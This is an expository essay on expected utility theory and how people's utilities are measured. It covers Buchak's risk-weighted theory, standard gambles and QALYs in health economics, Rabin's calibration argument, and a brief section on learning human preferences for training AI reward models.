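The philosopher Lara Buchak made that argument in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Suppose the patient has pain in her back and in her hands, and relief in one is worth the same to her whether or not she also gets relief in the other. One treatment has an even chance of curing both and otherwise does nothing. Another is certain to cure exactly one, with an even chance of either. If each cure adds 1 to her utility, both treatments have an expected utility of 1, so she should be indifferent. But many people would prefer to be sure of some relief. Expected utility theory can accommodate this preference only if a second cure is worth less to her than the first, which contradicts the assumption that each is worth the same with or without the other.

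Buchak says a person has to settle three things: how much she values each outcome, how likely each one is, and how much weight to give worse possibilities relative to better ones. Expected utility theory leaves the values to the person but fixes the weights. Buchak thinks the person may choose the weights too, because a rational person takes suitable means to her ends, and people can reasonably differ over whether to secure a minimum or try for more. Buchak's risk-weighted theory uses the same formula as Quiggin's rank-dependent utility, where *r*(*p*) is the weight given to a chance *p* of getting a given outcome or better. But Buchak offers it as a standard of rationality, in which the weights reflect what the person cares about rather than a misjudgement of the odds.

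With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the all-or-nothing treatment is worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and the other is still worth 1. The same function produces Allais's choices if the utility of 100 million is between about 34% and 82% of the utility of 500 million.

The best objection is that such a person will sometimes turn down free information. Suppose that *r*(*p*) = *p*² and the three prizes have utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1. She values A at 0.8 and B at about 0.786, so she chooses A. Before she chooses, someone offers to tell her whether the ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, A and B pay the same. If it is, A gives her 100 million for certain, worth 0.8, and B gives her a 10-in-11 chance of 500 million, worth (10/11)², or about 0.826, so she will choose B. Listening is therefore equivalent to choosing B in advance, and since she prefers A, she should refuse to listen, and even pay a little not to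 hear. Someone who maximises expected utility never has to refuse free information, because it can't lower the expected utility of their best plan.

Buchak accepts this consequence. Before hearing the news, the person may reasonably want to avoid the risk that it might lead her into a gamble that leaves her with nothing. But she would welcome the same gamble after hearing the news, so her attitude to the spread of outcomes depends on when she considers it. This makes the theory less attractive as a standard for everyone, but it doesn't show that a particular patient cares only about averages. If she stands by her answers after hearing the objection, a modeller who "corrects" them is replacing her values with somebody else's.

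With *r*(*p*) = *p*², as with the weights used earlier, the patient's answer of 85% gives the pain a utility of about 0.72 instead of 0.85. Asking about a 20% chance of the pain would not reveal this difference, because squaring affects both sides of that comparison equally. She would answer 17%, just as an expected-utility maximiser would, so her actual answer of 12% needs a different curve or a different explanation. A better test is to ask her to choose between the pain for certain and a coin toss between the pain and the 85% operation. By independence she should be indifferent, but with these weights the coin toss has a utility of only about 0.67, so she would choose the pain.

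## Measuring a person's utilities

The patient's utility of 0.85 for chronic pain came from her answer to a single question. A modeller can estimate such numbers by asking people to compare gambles, or by looking for utilities that would explain choices they have already made.

### Betting nickels on poker dice

In 1949 the statistician Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in psychology, tried to measure people's utilities by offering them bets. They published the experiment in 1951, and Moscati describes it in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. Ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen each received a dollar at the start of every session. The experimenters showed them a poker hand made of five dice, such as 66431, along with the sum they could win and the odds of beating the hand. A player who took the bet rolled five dice,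 won the sum if the roll was better, and otherwise lost five cents.

Mosteller and Nogee gave no change in money a utility of 0 and losing five cents a utility of −1. If a player with a chance *p* of winning is indifferent between betting and not betting when the prize is *M*, then

*p* × *u*(*M*) + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 0, so *u*(*M*) = (1 − *p*)/*p*.

One of the hands gave a player about a one-in-three chance of winning, so the prize that made the player indifferent had a utility of 2. A player who valued money in proportion to its amount would be indifferent at ten cents. A player who needed fifteen cents had a utility curve that flattened as the prize grew. The experimenters used seven hands to find seven points on each player's curve and joined them with straight lines.

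They adjusted the prize rather than the odds because most people are more familiar with money than with probabilities. They also had to decide what counts as indifference, since a player either bets or doesn't. They offered the same bets many times and called a player indifferent to a bet when he accepted it half the time.

Mosteller and Nogee got utility curves for everyone except one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic. The students' curves tended to flatten and the guardsmen's to steepen. They then used the curves to predict choices between more complicated bets, with two hands to beat and two prizes. The predictions were "not so good as might be hoped", in their words, but generally went in the right direction.

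The psychologist Ward Edwards found a more basic problem. The calculation assumes that a player treats a one-in-three chance as one in three. If players distort the odds, the equation has two unknowns, the utility of the prize and the weight the player gives to the chance of winning it, and one answer can't determine both. In a 1954 experiment, the philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel tried to avoid this by looking for an event that each student treated as exactly as likely as its opposite, so that the two weights were equal and cancelled out. In a follow-up by Davidson and Suppes with classical records as prizes, the seven music students often chose intransitively. Most other researchers kept using the stated probabilities. According to Moscati's *Expected utility theory and experimental utility measurement, 1950–1985* (2017), confidence in the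 measurements lasted through the 1950s but had given way to scepticism by the mid-1970s.

### Turning 0.85 into life years

Medical researchers adopted the standard gamble and reversed Mosteller and Nogee's design, fixing the outcomes and varying the probability. In a typical study, *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities* (van Osch, Wakker and colleagues, 2004), 45 healthy people imagined six states of rheumatoid arthritis. For each state, a computer offered a choice between living with it for the rest of a normal lifespan and a gamble between good health for the same time and death within a week. The computer raised and lowered the probability of good health until the person found the two options equally good.

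Health economists use the resulting numbers to calculate quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. They multiply the years a person spends in a state of health by the weight of that state, where full health has a weight of 1 and death 0. Suppose the patient has ten years left unless a treatment kills her at once. Her options are then worth:

| Option | Calculation | QALYs |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's operation | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
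| Experimental drug | 0.5 × 10 + 0.45 × 10 × 0.85 | 8.825 |
| Living with the pain | 10 × 0.85 | 8.5 |

These are her earlier expected utilities multiplied by ten, so nothing about the ranking has changed.

When options differ in length, multiplying quality by years adds the assumption that utility is proportional to time. A QALY total is a VNM utility only for someone whose utility meets that assumption. QALYs treat five healthy years for certain as exactly as good as an even chance of ten healthy years or immediate death. The four axioms don't require this, and most people disagree with it. About 65% of van Osch and colleagues' respondents would have accepted fewer sure years than the average of such a gamble. For the median respondent, utility was proportional to years of life raised to the power 0.8, which makes an even chance of forty years or immediate death worth about seventeen sure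 years instead of the twenty that QALYs imply.

Health services also use QALYs to decide what to pay for, and here the exact weight matters more. Suppose a new tablet would free the patient from pain for all ten years at a cost of $90,000. If her weight is 0.85, the tablet gains her 1.5 QALYs, which cost $60,000 each. A health service that pays up to $50,000 per QALY would refuse it.

### Other questions, other answers

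Instead of asking the patient for a probability, the interviewer could have fixed the probability and asked for a sure equivalent. He might ask how many years with the pain would be as good as an 85% chance of ten healthy years and a 15% chance of immediate death. She has already said that ten years with the pain are as good as this gamble, so her answer should be ten. But John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker showed in 1985 that asking for a probability gives systematically higher utilities than asking for a sure equivalent. If she answers 11.4 years, and utility is proportional to time, the weight for pain is 0.85 × 10/11.4, or about 0.75, rather than 0.85.

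A third method, the time trade-off, avoids gambles. The interviewer asks how many healthy years would be as good as ten years with the pain, and divides the answer by ten. An answer of seven and a half years gives a weight of 0.75. Standard gambles usually produce higher weights than time trade-offs do.

The traditional explanation for why time trade-offs give lower weights than standard gambles was that people value nearby years more than distant ones. The years a patient gives up in a time trade-off are her last ones, so she minds losing them less than the calculation assumes, and the weight comes out too low. *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities* (Bleichrodt 2002) argues that this explains only part of the difference, because the standard gamble has errors of its own, which mostly raise the weight. People underweight large probabilities, so the patient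 asks for a higher chance of recovery than she would if she weighted the probabilities accurately. And if she thinks of her present condition as the starting point, death is a loss and recovery a gain. She then asks for better odds because losses matter more to her than gains.

Loss aversion also raises the answers to a time trade-off, because the patient has to give up years to gain health. So does scale compatibility, the tendency to pay most attention to whatever quantity the answer is in. Because she answers in years, she focuses on them and gives up fewer. To tell the two effects apart, Bleichrodt suggests asking how many years with the pain are as good as seven and a half healthy ones, so that she gives up health to gain years. Loss aversion should then lower the resulting weight, while scale compatibility should still raise it.

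Scale compatibility can make people contradict their own choices. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, two psychologists, reported the best-known example in 1971. They offered students pairs of bets like these:

| Bet | Win | Lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

The students chose between the bets and later stated a price for each. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students did this in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected careless procedures and repeated the experiment in 1979 with more controls, but the reversals remained.

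Suppose a student prices the safer bet at $4 and the riskier one at $5, but chooses the safer bet. If each price is the sum he considers exactly as good as the bet, then by transitivity he should choose the riskier one. Either his preferences are intransitive or his prices don't measure how good he considers the bets. Scale compatibility supports the second reading, since a person who has to answer in dollars will focus most on the $16. *Expected Utility Theory with Imprecise Probability Perception* offers a different explanation, that people have only a vague understanding of numerical probabilities. On either account, a modeller who collected only prices would predict the wrong choices.

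### Correcting the answer

If the biases are regular enough, it should be possible to correct for them. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed formulas for this in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*. They kept expected utility as the standard for choosing a treatment but used prospect theory to interpret people's answers in interviews.

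Suppose first that the patient weights probabilities and has no special aversion to losses. As before, the utility of the pain is then *w*(0.85) on Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curve. Their own estimate of its parameter for gains was 0.61, which makes the curve more pronounced than the value of 0.7 used earlier. The calculation is

*w*(0.85) = 0.85^0.61 / (0.85^0.61 + 0.15^0.61)^(1/0.61) = 0.906/1.385 ≈ 0.65.

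Loss aversion lowers the number further. Let *U* be the utility of the pain and take the pain as her starting point. The operation offers a gain of 1 − *U* if she recovers and a loss of *U* if she dies. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, and gave losses a slightly different weighting curve, on which a 15% chance has a weight of 0.217. She is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

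0.654 × (1 − *U*) = 2.25 × 0.217 × *U*, so *U* ≈ 0.57.

| How the modeller treats her answer of 85% | Utility of pain | QALYs in ten years of pain | Cost per QALY of the $90,000 tablet |
|---|---|---|---|
| At face value | 0.85 | 8.5 | $60,000 |
| Correcting for loss aversion only | 0.72 | 7.2 | $32,000 |
| Correcting for weighting only | 0.65 | 6.5 | $26,000 |
| Correcting for both | 0.57 | 5.7 | $21,000 |

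The health service that refused the tablet would pay for it after any of these corrections.

The full correction also explains her answer of 11.4 years. In that question the gamble is fixed, and experiments suggest that people then take death as their starting point, so every outcome is a gain. The gamble is worth 0.654 to her, and 11.4 years with the pain are worth 1.14 × 0.57, which is about the same. A modeller who took her answers at face value would therefore put her utility for pain at 0.85 or 0.75, depending on the question, when it is 0.57. In the 2001 experiment, the correction removed the discrepancy between the two kinds of question.

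Later tests mostly support the correction. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured loss aversion, probability weights and the utility of life years separately for each of 99 students, instead of using Tversky and Kahneman's averages. Standard gambles and time trade-offs gave significantly different weights for three health states before correction, but not after it.

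But two methods can agree and both be wrong. Van Osch and colleagues found that the standard gamble came closest to the time trade-off when they treated every outcome as a gain, which leaves out loss aversion. They think the weights from this version are probably still too high, because they had asked people to imagine the illness as their present state. The version with both corrections gave lower weights than the time trade-off, and they conclude that the time trade-off overstates utilities too. The correct weight depends on the starting point that people have in mind, and little is known about how they choose it.

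These experiments also leave out some of the people whose preferences are hardest to fit. In 2001, Bleichrodt and colleagues excluded two people who refused to make any trade-offs, leaving 48 in the analysis. Van Osch and colleagues excluded a respondent who objected, "God decides what will happen, not I." Such people may violate completeness or continuity, and if so, they have no utility to measure. An average of the remaining answers describes only people who are willing to make trade-offs.

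Other ways of asking need less correction. In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) compared five kinds of question with 65 economics students in Murcia. Expected utility failed when one option was certain, and prospect theory did better. When both options were risky, they found no violations of either theory. An interviewer could therefore ask the patient what chance of full health is as good as a 35% chance of living with the pain, with death otherwise in both cases, and divide her answer by 0.35. She answered a question of this kind earlier, when she said that a 12% chance of full health was as good as a 20% chance of the pain. Her answer implied a utility of 0.6, much closer to the corrected figures than to 0.85.

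Another method, by Wakker and Deneffe, works even if nobody knows how a person distorts the odds. Suppose two treatments depend on the same coin toss. The first gives the patient 20 years of life on heads and 2 on tails. The second gives her only 1 year on tails, and she says it would need to give her 22 on heads to be as good. The interviewer then changes the 20 to 22 and asks again, and she says 25. If *w* is the weight she gives to heads, her two answers mean that

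*w*[*u*(22) − *u*(20)] = (1 − *w*)[*u*(2) − *u*(1)] = *w*[*u*(25) − *u*(22)].

So the step from 20 to 22 years adds as much utility as the step from 22 to 25, whatever *w* is. The drawbacks are that the interview is longer, the gambles are more complicated, and an early mistake affects all the later answers because each question uses the previous answer.

The correction raises a difficulty that better measurement can't remove. If the patient's utility for pain is 0.57, expected utility favours any operation with a survival rate above 57%. A doctor who followed the corrected number would recommend an operation that kills four patients in ten, even though the patient has said she would refuse one that kills two in ten. Bleichrodt defends this kind of advice by arguing that weighting and loss aversion are biases, and that expected utility had no serious alternative as a standard for decisions.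 Buchak has since proposed an alternative in which the weights can be part of what a person cares about. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker recommended the formulas only where an interviewer cannot go back to the person and resolve the conflict. That condition fits a health service working from survey averages, but not a surgeon who can talk to the patient.

### Curves that explain behaviour

Interviews are slow, and people may not do what they say. The other approach infers utilities from the choices people have already made. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage used it in 1948 to explain why the same family buys both fire insurance and lottery tickets, each of which costs more than it pays out on average. Bernoulli's flattening curve explains the insurance but implies that buying the lottery ticket is a mistake. Friedman and Savage proposed a curve that flattens at low incomes, steepens in the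 middle, and flattens again at the top.

Suppose a man has $30,000, and small gains or losses change his utility by 1 unit per $1,000. A fire would cost him $20,000 and lower his utility by 100 units, because each dollar lost matters more as he gets poorer. Winning $170,000 would add 300 units, because it would lift him into a different way of life. He has a 1% chance of a fire. Insurance costs $300, or 0.3 units, and removes an expected loss of 1 unit, so he buys it, even though his expected loss in money is only $200. A lottery ticket costs $100, or 0.1 units, and gives him one chance in 2,000 of winning the $170,000. That chance adds about 0.15 units, so he buys the ticket too, even though it is worth only $85 on average.

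Friedman and Savage's curve fits these purchases, but other curves would too. Someone who overweights small chances would buy the same insurance and the same lottery ticket even if his utility function were a straight line. The explanation also requires the curve's steep middle section to start near each buyer's present wealth, but people buy tickets at all levels of wealth. Harry Markowitz pointed out in 1952 that a person in the middle of that section should want to gamble a large part of his fortune at fair odds, which few people do. He suggested measuring wealth from a person's customary level instead of from zero.

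### Refusing $110

The economist Matthew Rabin showed in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000) that the usual flattening curve has a similar problem. Many people would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If a person would do so at every level of wealth, and maximises the expected utility of her wealth with a curve that never steepens, then she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

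The proof compares blocks of money. Call the utility of the last $100 she owns one unit.

1. She refuses the bet, so the next $110 would add at most one unit.
2. If she were $110 richer, she would still refuse. The second $110 would therefore add no more than the $100 just below it. That $100 is the upper part of the first $110, and since the curve never steepens, it adds at most 100/110 of what the whole $110 adds. The second block adds at most 10/11 of a unit.
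3. The same argument makes each further block worth at most 10/11 of the one before. All the money in the world adds at most 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units.
4. Going down, the second $100 she could lose is worth at least one unit, like the first. If she were $200 poorer, she would still refuse the bet, so the third $100 is worth at least as much as the $110 just above it. Each of those dollars is worth at least a hundredth of a unit, so the third $100 is worth at least 1.1 units, and so is the fourth.
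5. Every further $200 multiplies this by 1.1 again. Losing $1,000 costs at least 2 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641), or about 12.2 units.

An even chance of losing 12.2 units or gaining 11 is a bad bet, even if the 11 units stand for a billion dollars.

The argument does not require her to refuse the bet at every level of wealth. Rabin calculates that someone who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever she has less than $350,000 would, with $340,000, also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670. He also discusses a colleague of Samuelson's who refused a single even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200 but would have accepted a hundred of them. A hundred such bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and about one chance in 2,300 of losing any money. A flattening utility curve could explain the single refusal only if the colleague would value a dollar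 800 billion billion times as much if he were $10,000 poorer.

Mosteller and Nogee's students played for between 2.5 cents and about five dollars. A utility curve for wealth is almost straight over such small sums, so the flattening in the students' curves can't show how they valued wealth. Rabin thinks loss aversion and the habit of judging each bet on its own explain the flattening better.

James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied that the result affects only the expected utility of wealth. According to Schechter's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2006), they argued that a utility function for income avoids the problem. Its outcomes are gains and losses, so her refusal at one level of wealth places no limits on the value of larger sums at another. They are right that the four axioms don't require outcomes to be levels of wealth. But "$50,000, after losing $100" and "$50,000, after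 gaining $110" are then different outcomes, and the modeller has redescribed them to fit the choices, which is much the same as adding the starting point from prospect theory. In a 2019 experiment summarised in Wakker's *Papers, Books, & Their Abstracts*, the refusals were due entirely to the starting point, with no contribution from curved utility or probability weights.

Replacing expected utility with another theory doesn't by itself solve the problem, because similar arguments apply to general alternatives, as Safra and Segal (2008) showed in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*. Modellers can't safely extrapolate a utility curve from small stakes to large ones, or the reverse. A curve fitted to a person's small bets leads to absurd advice about her pension, and one fitted to her pension predicts that she will accept small bets she refuses.

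### Choices with errors in them

Recorded choices also contradict one another, so no utility function fits them all exactly. Modellers usually deal with this by assuming that people choose the better option more often than the worse one, and more reliably when the difference is large. The most common version gives the probability of choosing *L* over *M* as

P(*L* over *M*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[EU(*L*) − EU(*M*)])),

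where β measures how consistent the person is. If β is zero, she chooses at random, as Mosteller and Nogee's erratic student may have done. As β grows, she becomes more and more certain to choose the option with the higher expected utility. When the two are equal she chooses each half the time, which was Mosteller and Nogee's definition of indifference.

Suppose the interviewer offers the patient two operations many times, mixed in with other questions. She accepts the one with a 90% survival rate 73% of the time, and the one with an 80% rate 27% of the time. The formula turns these frequencies into

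β(0.9 − *u*) = 1 and β(0.8 − *u*) = −1,

where *u* is the utility of pain, so *u* = 0.85 and β = 20. With more questions the equations will not all hold exactly, and the modeller looks for the values that make her actual choices most probable.

The model assumes that her errors scatter around her true preference. If they all go in the same direction, the estimated utility includes them. A patient whose utility for pain is 0.57, but who underweights large probabilities and dreads losses, would also accept about half the time at 85%. The model would again fit well and give a utility of 0.85, and nothing in the result would show that this was wrong.

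The modeller can add weights and loss aversion to the formula and estimate them as well, given enough different questions. But this only moves the problem. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann put it in general terms in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). Any account of a person's behaviour has two parts, what she wants and how she gets from her wants to her choices. The choices show only the combined result. All of the following fit a patient who accepts operations with a survival rate above 85% and refuses the rest:

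| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Full health 1, pain 0.85, death 0 | Takes the higher expected utility |
| Full health 1, pain 0.57, death 0 | Weights probabilities and dreads losses |
| Full health 0, pain 0.15, death 1 | Takes the lower expected utility |
| Nothing | Follows the rule "accept above 85%" |

Other gambles could distinguish the second row from the first, because the weights would change her answers to them. In the third row she longs for death and always does the opposite of what she wants, so she would make exactly the same choices as in the first, and no choice of any kind could reveal which row is correct.

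Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Nobody believes the third row, and it seems needlessly strange, but flipping the sign of every utility and having her take the lower number adds almost nothing to the length of a description. The fourth row only restates her behaviour. A modeller would like to find an account with human values in one column and all the known human biases in the other, but that account is probably longer than any of these because it must also record which of her choices were mistakes.

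A modeller therefore has to assume something about people that their choices don't show, for instance that they rarely want to die, or that they choose better when calm and well informed. Such assumptions are often easy to defend, but they become contentious in cases like the patient's. Even if her other answers show exactly how she weights probabilities, Bleichrodt would correct the weights, whereas Buchak would respect them.

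### Learning preferences for AI systems

Developers of AI systems fit noisy-choice models on a very large scale. To train a language model, they show people pairs of answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then fit a score, called a reward, to each answer, using the formula above with rewards in place of expected utilities. Finally, they train the language model to get the highest average reward.

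The reward is averaged like a VNM utility, but it comes from people's choices between finished answers, not gambles. The gap in reward between two answers depends on how consistently people chose one over the other. If 99% of them prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, the gap is 4.6 with β set to 1. If they split evenly over whether the patient should have the operation, the gap between the two recommendations is zero, however much the question matters to them. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives no reason to average such numbers. For that, the developers would have to ask people about gambles between answers and check that their choices satisfied the axioms.

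Giving each answer a single reward also assumes that people's preferences are complete and transitive. *Beyond Bradley–Terry Models* (Zhang et al., 2025) gives each answer several numbers instead, so the model can represent people whose preferences among three answers form a cycle. This helps predict their choices, but the developers still have to decide which of the three answers the system should give.

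Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the wider assumption that human values are preferences and that a rational agent must maximise expected utility. They point out that people may have values they can't rank against each other, and that people often construct preferences from their values when they have to choose. They want AI systems to follow standards that suit the system's role and that the people affected have agreed on, much as we judge a doctor by the standards of medicine and not only by whether patients get what they ask for. A system advising the patient would then have to inform her honestly and respect her decision, which it could do without putting a number on her pain, although a health service deciding whether to buy the $90,000 tablet would still need that number.

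## Reading what the numbers mean

Even if the patient satisfies all four axioms and her utility for living with the pain is 0.85 on a scale from death (0) to full health (1), people can misread the number. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions* follows the axioms with a list of fallacies common among newcomers. One concerns comparisons between people, which raise separate problems. The rest arise with a single person's utilities.

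### Explaining a preference by its utility

The pain's utility of 0.85 comes from the patient's preferences, as the proof of the theorem showed. Luce and Raiffa therefore call it a fallacy to say that she prefers the surgeon's operation to the pain because its expected utility is higher, 0.9 against 0.85.

Utilities can still give her a reason if she uses them as a guide. An adviser can tell her to choose the operation over the experimental drug because 0.9 is more than 0.8825, which is shorthand for an argument from axioms she accepts and her own judgement about the pain. If she then looks closely at the two treatments and still prefers the drug, she has to give up this preference, her earlier judgement or one of the axioms, and the calculation doesn't determine which.

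### Counting caution twice

A careful adviser who thinks that averages ignore risk might subtract the variance of the utilities. The operation has a utility of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and its score falls from 0.9 to 0.81. The pain is certain, so its score stays at 0.85, and he tells her to decline the operation.

But she has already said she would accept any survival rate above 85%. Her fear of dying in surgery was part of that answer and is one reason the pain's utility is as high as 0.85, so the adviser has counted her fear twice. With a survival rate of *p*, his score is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², and he would turn down every operation with a survival rate below about 92%.

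A person can reasonably penalise the spread of a gamble's prizes when the prizes are sums of money. He may, for example, prefer a certain $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If his utility is the square root of the dollar amount, the certain $50 has a utility of about 7.1 and the gamble has an expected utility of 5, so the utilities already include the penalty. Luce and Raiffa add that if a person preferred a smaller spread of *utilities* at the same average, he would have no VNM utility function. The earlier patient who subtracted the variance of her pain-free days was in a similar position, and she violated independence.

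### Paying $9 to avoid losing $10

The most tempting mistake is to read a difference in utility as strength of preference, meaning how much more a person wants one outcome than another when no gambles are involved. Full health is 0.15 above the pain, and the pain is 0.85 above death. On this reading, she wants to avoid death between five and six times as much as she wants to be rid of the pain.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern encouraged this reading with their example of the three drinks. If the person who ranks tea above coffee and coffee above milk chooses the coffee over an even chance of tea or milk, then

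*u*(coffee) > ½*u*(tea) + ½*u*(milk),

which we can rearrange as

*u*(coffee) − *u*(milk) > *u*(tea) − *u*(coffee).

Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought this was a plausible basis for estimating that the person prefers coffee to milk more strongly than they prefer tea to coffee.

Luce and Raiffa apply the same reasoning to a man who dislikes gambling and is indifferent between paying $9 for certain and an even chance of paying $10 or nothing. If paying nothing has a utility of 1 and paying $10 a utility of 0, paying $9 has a utility of ½. Going from paying $10 to $9 therefore adds as much utility as going from paying $9 to nothing. Luce and Raiffa reject the conclusion that he enjoys the two changes equally, since the first saves him one dollar and the second saves him nine.

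The two examples differ mainly in what we already know. Most people have a firm idea of how $1 compares with $9, and that idea conflicts with the utilities in the second example. Nobody has a similar idea of how strongly someone else prefers one drink to another, so nothing in the first example looks wrong. But the person may have chosen the coffee simply because he likes to know what he is about to drink.

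More questions about gambles would not settle the matter. The table gives two accounts of the man in Luce and Raiffa's example.

| Outcome | Strength of preference, account 1 | Strength of preference, account 2 | VNM utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pays $9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Pays $10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In account 1, the tenth dollar matters to him as much as the first nine together, and he has no particular feelings about risk. In account 2, every dollar matters equally and he is very cautious, so his VNM utility is his strength of preference raised to the power 0.301. Both accounts give the outcomes the same VNM utilities, so they imply the same choice between any two gambles over these outcomes. Asking about other sums, such as paying $5, would tell us more of his VNM utilities, but we could fit either account to them by changing the strengths or the curve that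 converts strengths into utilities. *The Ordinal Utility Under Uncertainty and the Measure of Risk Aversion* states the general theorem that if a person has both a VNM utility function and a measure of strength of preference, the first is an increasing function of the second, but the theorem does not specify which increasing function.

The patient's 0.85 is ambiguous in the same way. The pain may take little away from her life, or it may put her halfway between death and full health, and she is very reluctant to gamble with her life. A surgeon can decide which operations to offer her without knowing which is true, but anyone who wants to know how bad the pain is needs to find out.

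This kind of caution only bends the utility curve, so it is compatible with all four axioms and choices between gambles can't reveal it. They can reveal the probability weights that Quiggin and Buchak proposed, because those weights make people violate independence.

### What the founders meant

Von Neumann and Morgenstern partly withdrew their suggestion. In a footnote to their proof, they wrote that they had spoken of differences in utility "merely to facilitate the verbal discussion", and that such differences were not part of their axiomatic system. Many later writers missed this. In *Retrospective on the Utility Theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern*, Fishburn (1989) went through their remarks on utility line by line because misleading statements about the theory were still appearing 45 years later.

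*Between Worlds* (Moscati and Zappia, 2024) credits Daniel Ellsberg with being the first to clarify, in 1954, the peculiar sense in which von Neumann and Morgenstern used "utility". Ellsberg compared their method of measuring utility with that of nineteenth-century economists, who used the word to mean an amount of satisfaction. The two methods rely on different evidence, so there is no reason to expect them to give the same numbers.

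Others went further and doubted that there was anything else to measure. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility without risk "a meaningless concept". Savage warned in 1954 that people still sometimes confused his utility with the "now almost obsolete" notion of utility in riskless situations. Arrow and Savage were right that the axioms don't supply a measure of satisfaction, but this doesn't mean that no such measure exists. Luce and Raiffa, who were just as firm about the fallacy, didn't object to building a separate theory of utility differences.

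### Cardinal in one formula

In 1958, the economist William Baumol described VNM utility as "the cardinal utility which is ordinal". Econlib quotes his claim that the index is "just an ordinal measure" in the sense used by neoclassical economists. This seems to contradict the theorem, which allows only positive affine transformations of the index.

In *Choice-based cardinal utility*, Baccelli and Mongin (2016) resolve the conflict by distinguishing two meanings of "cardinal". A utility function is absolutely cardinal if positive affine transformations are the only changes it allows, whatever formula we use to combine the numbers. It is relatively cardinal if this holds only for a particular formula. VNM utility is relatively cardinal, because the restriction applies only if we rank lotteries by their average utility.

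A different formula can represent the same preferences. We replace each of the patient's utilities *u* with *v* = *e*ᵘ, which gives 2.72 for full health, 2.34 for the pain and 1 for death. Then, instead of averaging, we raise each number to the power of its probability and multiply the results. The surgeon's operation scores 2.72^0.9 × 1^0.1 = 2.46, which is higher than the pain's 2.34. An operation with an 80% survival rate scores 2.23, which is lower. The new formula always ranks options the same way as the old one, because it gives *e* raised to the expected utility. But it puts the pain 78% of the way from death to full health instead of 85%. Her preferences fit both formulas equally well, so we can't use them to determine which one has the right gaps between outcomes.

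Baumol was therefore right that the patient's ranking of lotteries does not single out one set of gaps. But calling the numbers just ordinal is misleading. Once we decide to score each lottery by the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' numbers, her preferences fix the ratios between the gaps, which an ordinary ordinal scale leaves open.

### Evidence without gambles

Baccelli and Mongin argue that economists who accept only ordinal utility usually hold three beliefs without separating them: that utility only represents preferences, that preferences only rank options, and that choices only reveal this ranking. One can accept the first and reject the other two, holding that a person prefers some things more strongly than others and that suitable choices can reveal this.

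Baccelli and Mongin find this position in the work of the philosopher Patrick Suppes. In 1955, Suppes and Muriel Winet proposed several ways to compare strengths of preference without gambles. In one, a housewife owns a toaster and a floor waxer, and can swap either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she prefers the first swap, the waffle iron is to her a bigger improvement on the toaster than the blender is on the waxer. In another, she says how much she would pay, or how hard she would work, for each swap.

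Both methods have problems. Swaps work well when both changes are improvements, but to compare two losses, someone has to force the patient to accept one, which rarely happens outside a laboratory. The method based on payments assumes that money is worth the same to her whatever else she has. Suppose she would pay $2,000 to go from severe pain to moderate pain, but only $1,000 to go from moderate pain to mild pain. The first step may be the larger one, or severe pain may keep her from enjoying anything she could buy, which makes the money easier to give up. When Luce and Suppes reviewed the subject in 1965, they knew of no experiment that had tried to measure utility differences in these ways.

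The interviewer could also ask her which step is larger. Von Neumann and Morgenstern distrusted such answers, but Suppes and Winet saw "little reason to be ashamed of direct appeals to introspection" in many areas of economics. Her answer may be unreliable, but it would at least be about the size of the steps, which her choices between gambles don't measure, however many she makes.

### One utility or two

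Wakker (1994), in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, wants to unify the two kinds of utility rather than keep them separate. Wakker argues that utilities are not much use if they only summarise choices between gambles. Mass, by comparison, became central to physics only when physicists found that different ways of measuring it gave the same result. In Wakker's view, a single number that also applied to welfare and taxation would justify large concessions in the theory, much as physicists accepted the artificial concept of potential energy because it preserved the law of conservation of energy.

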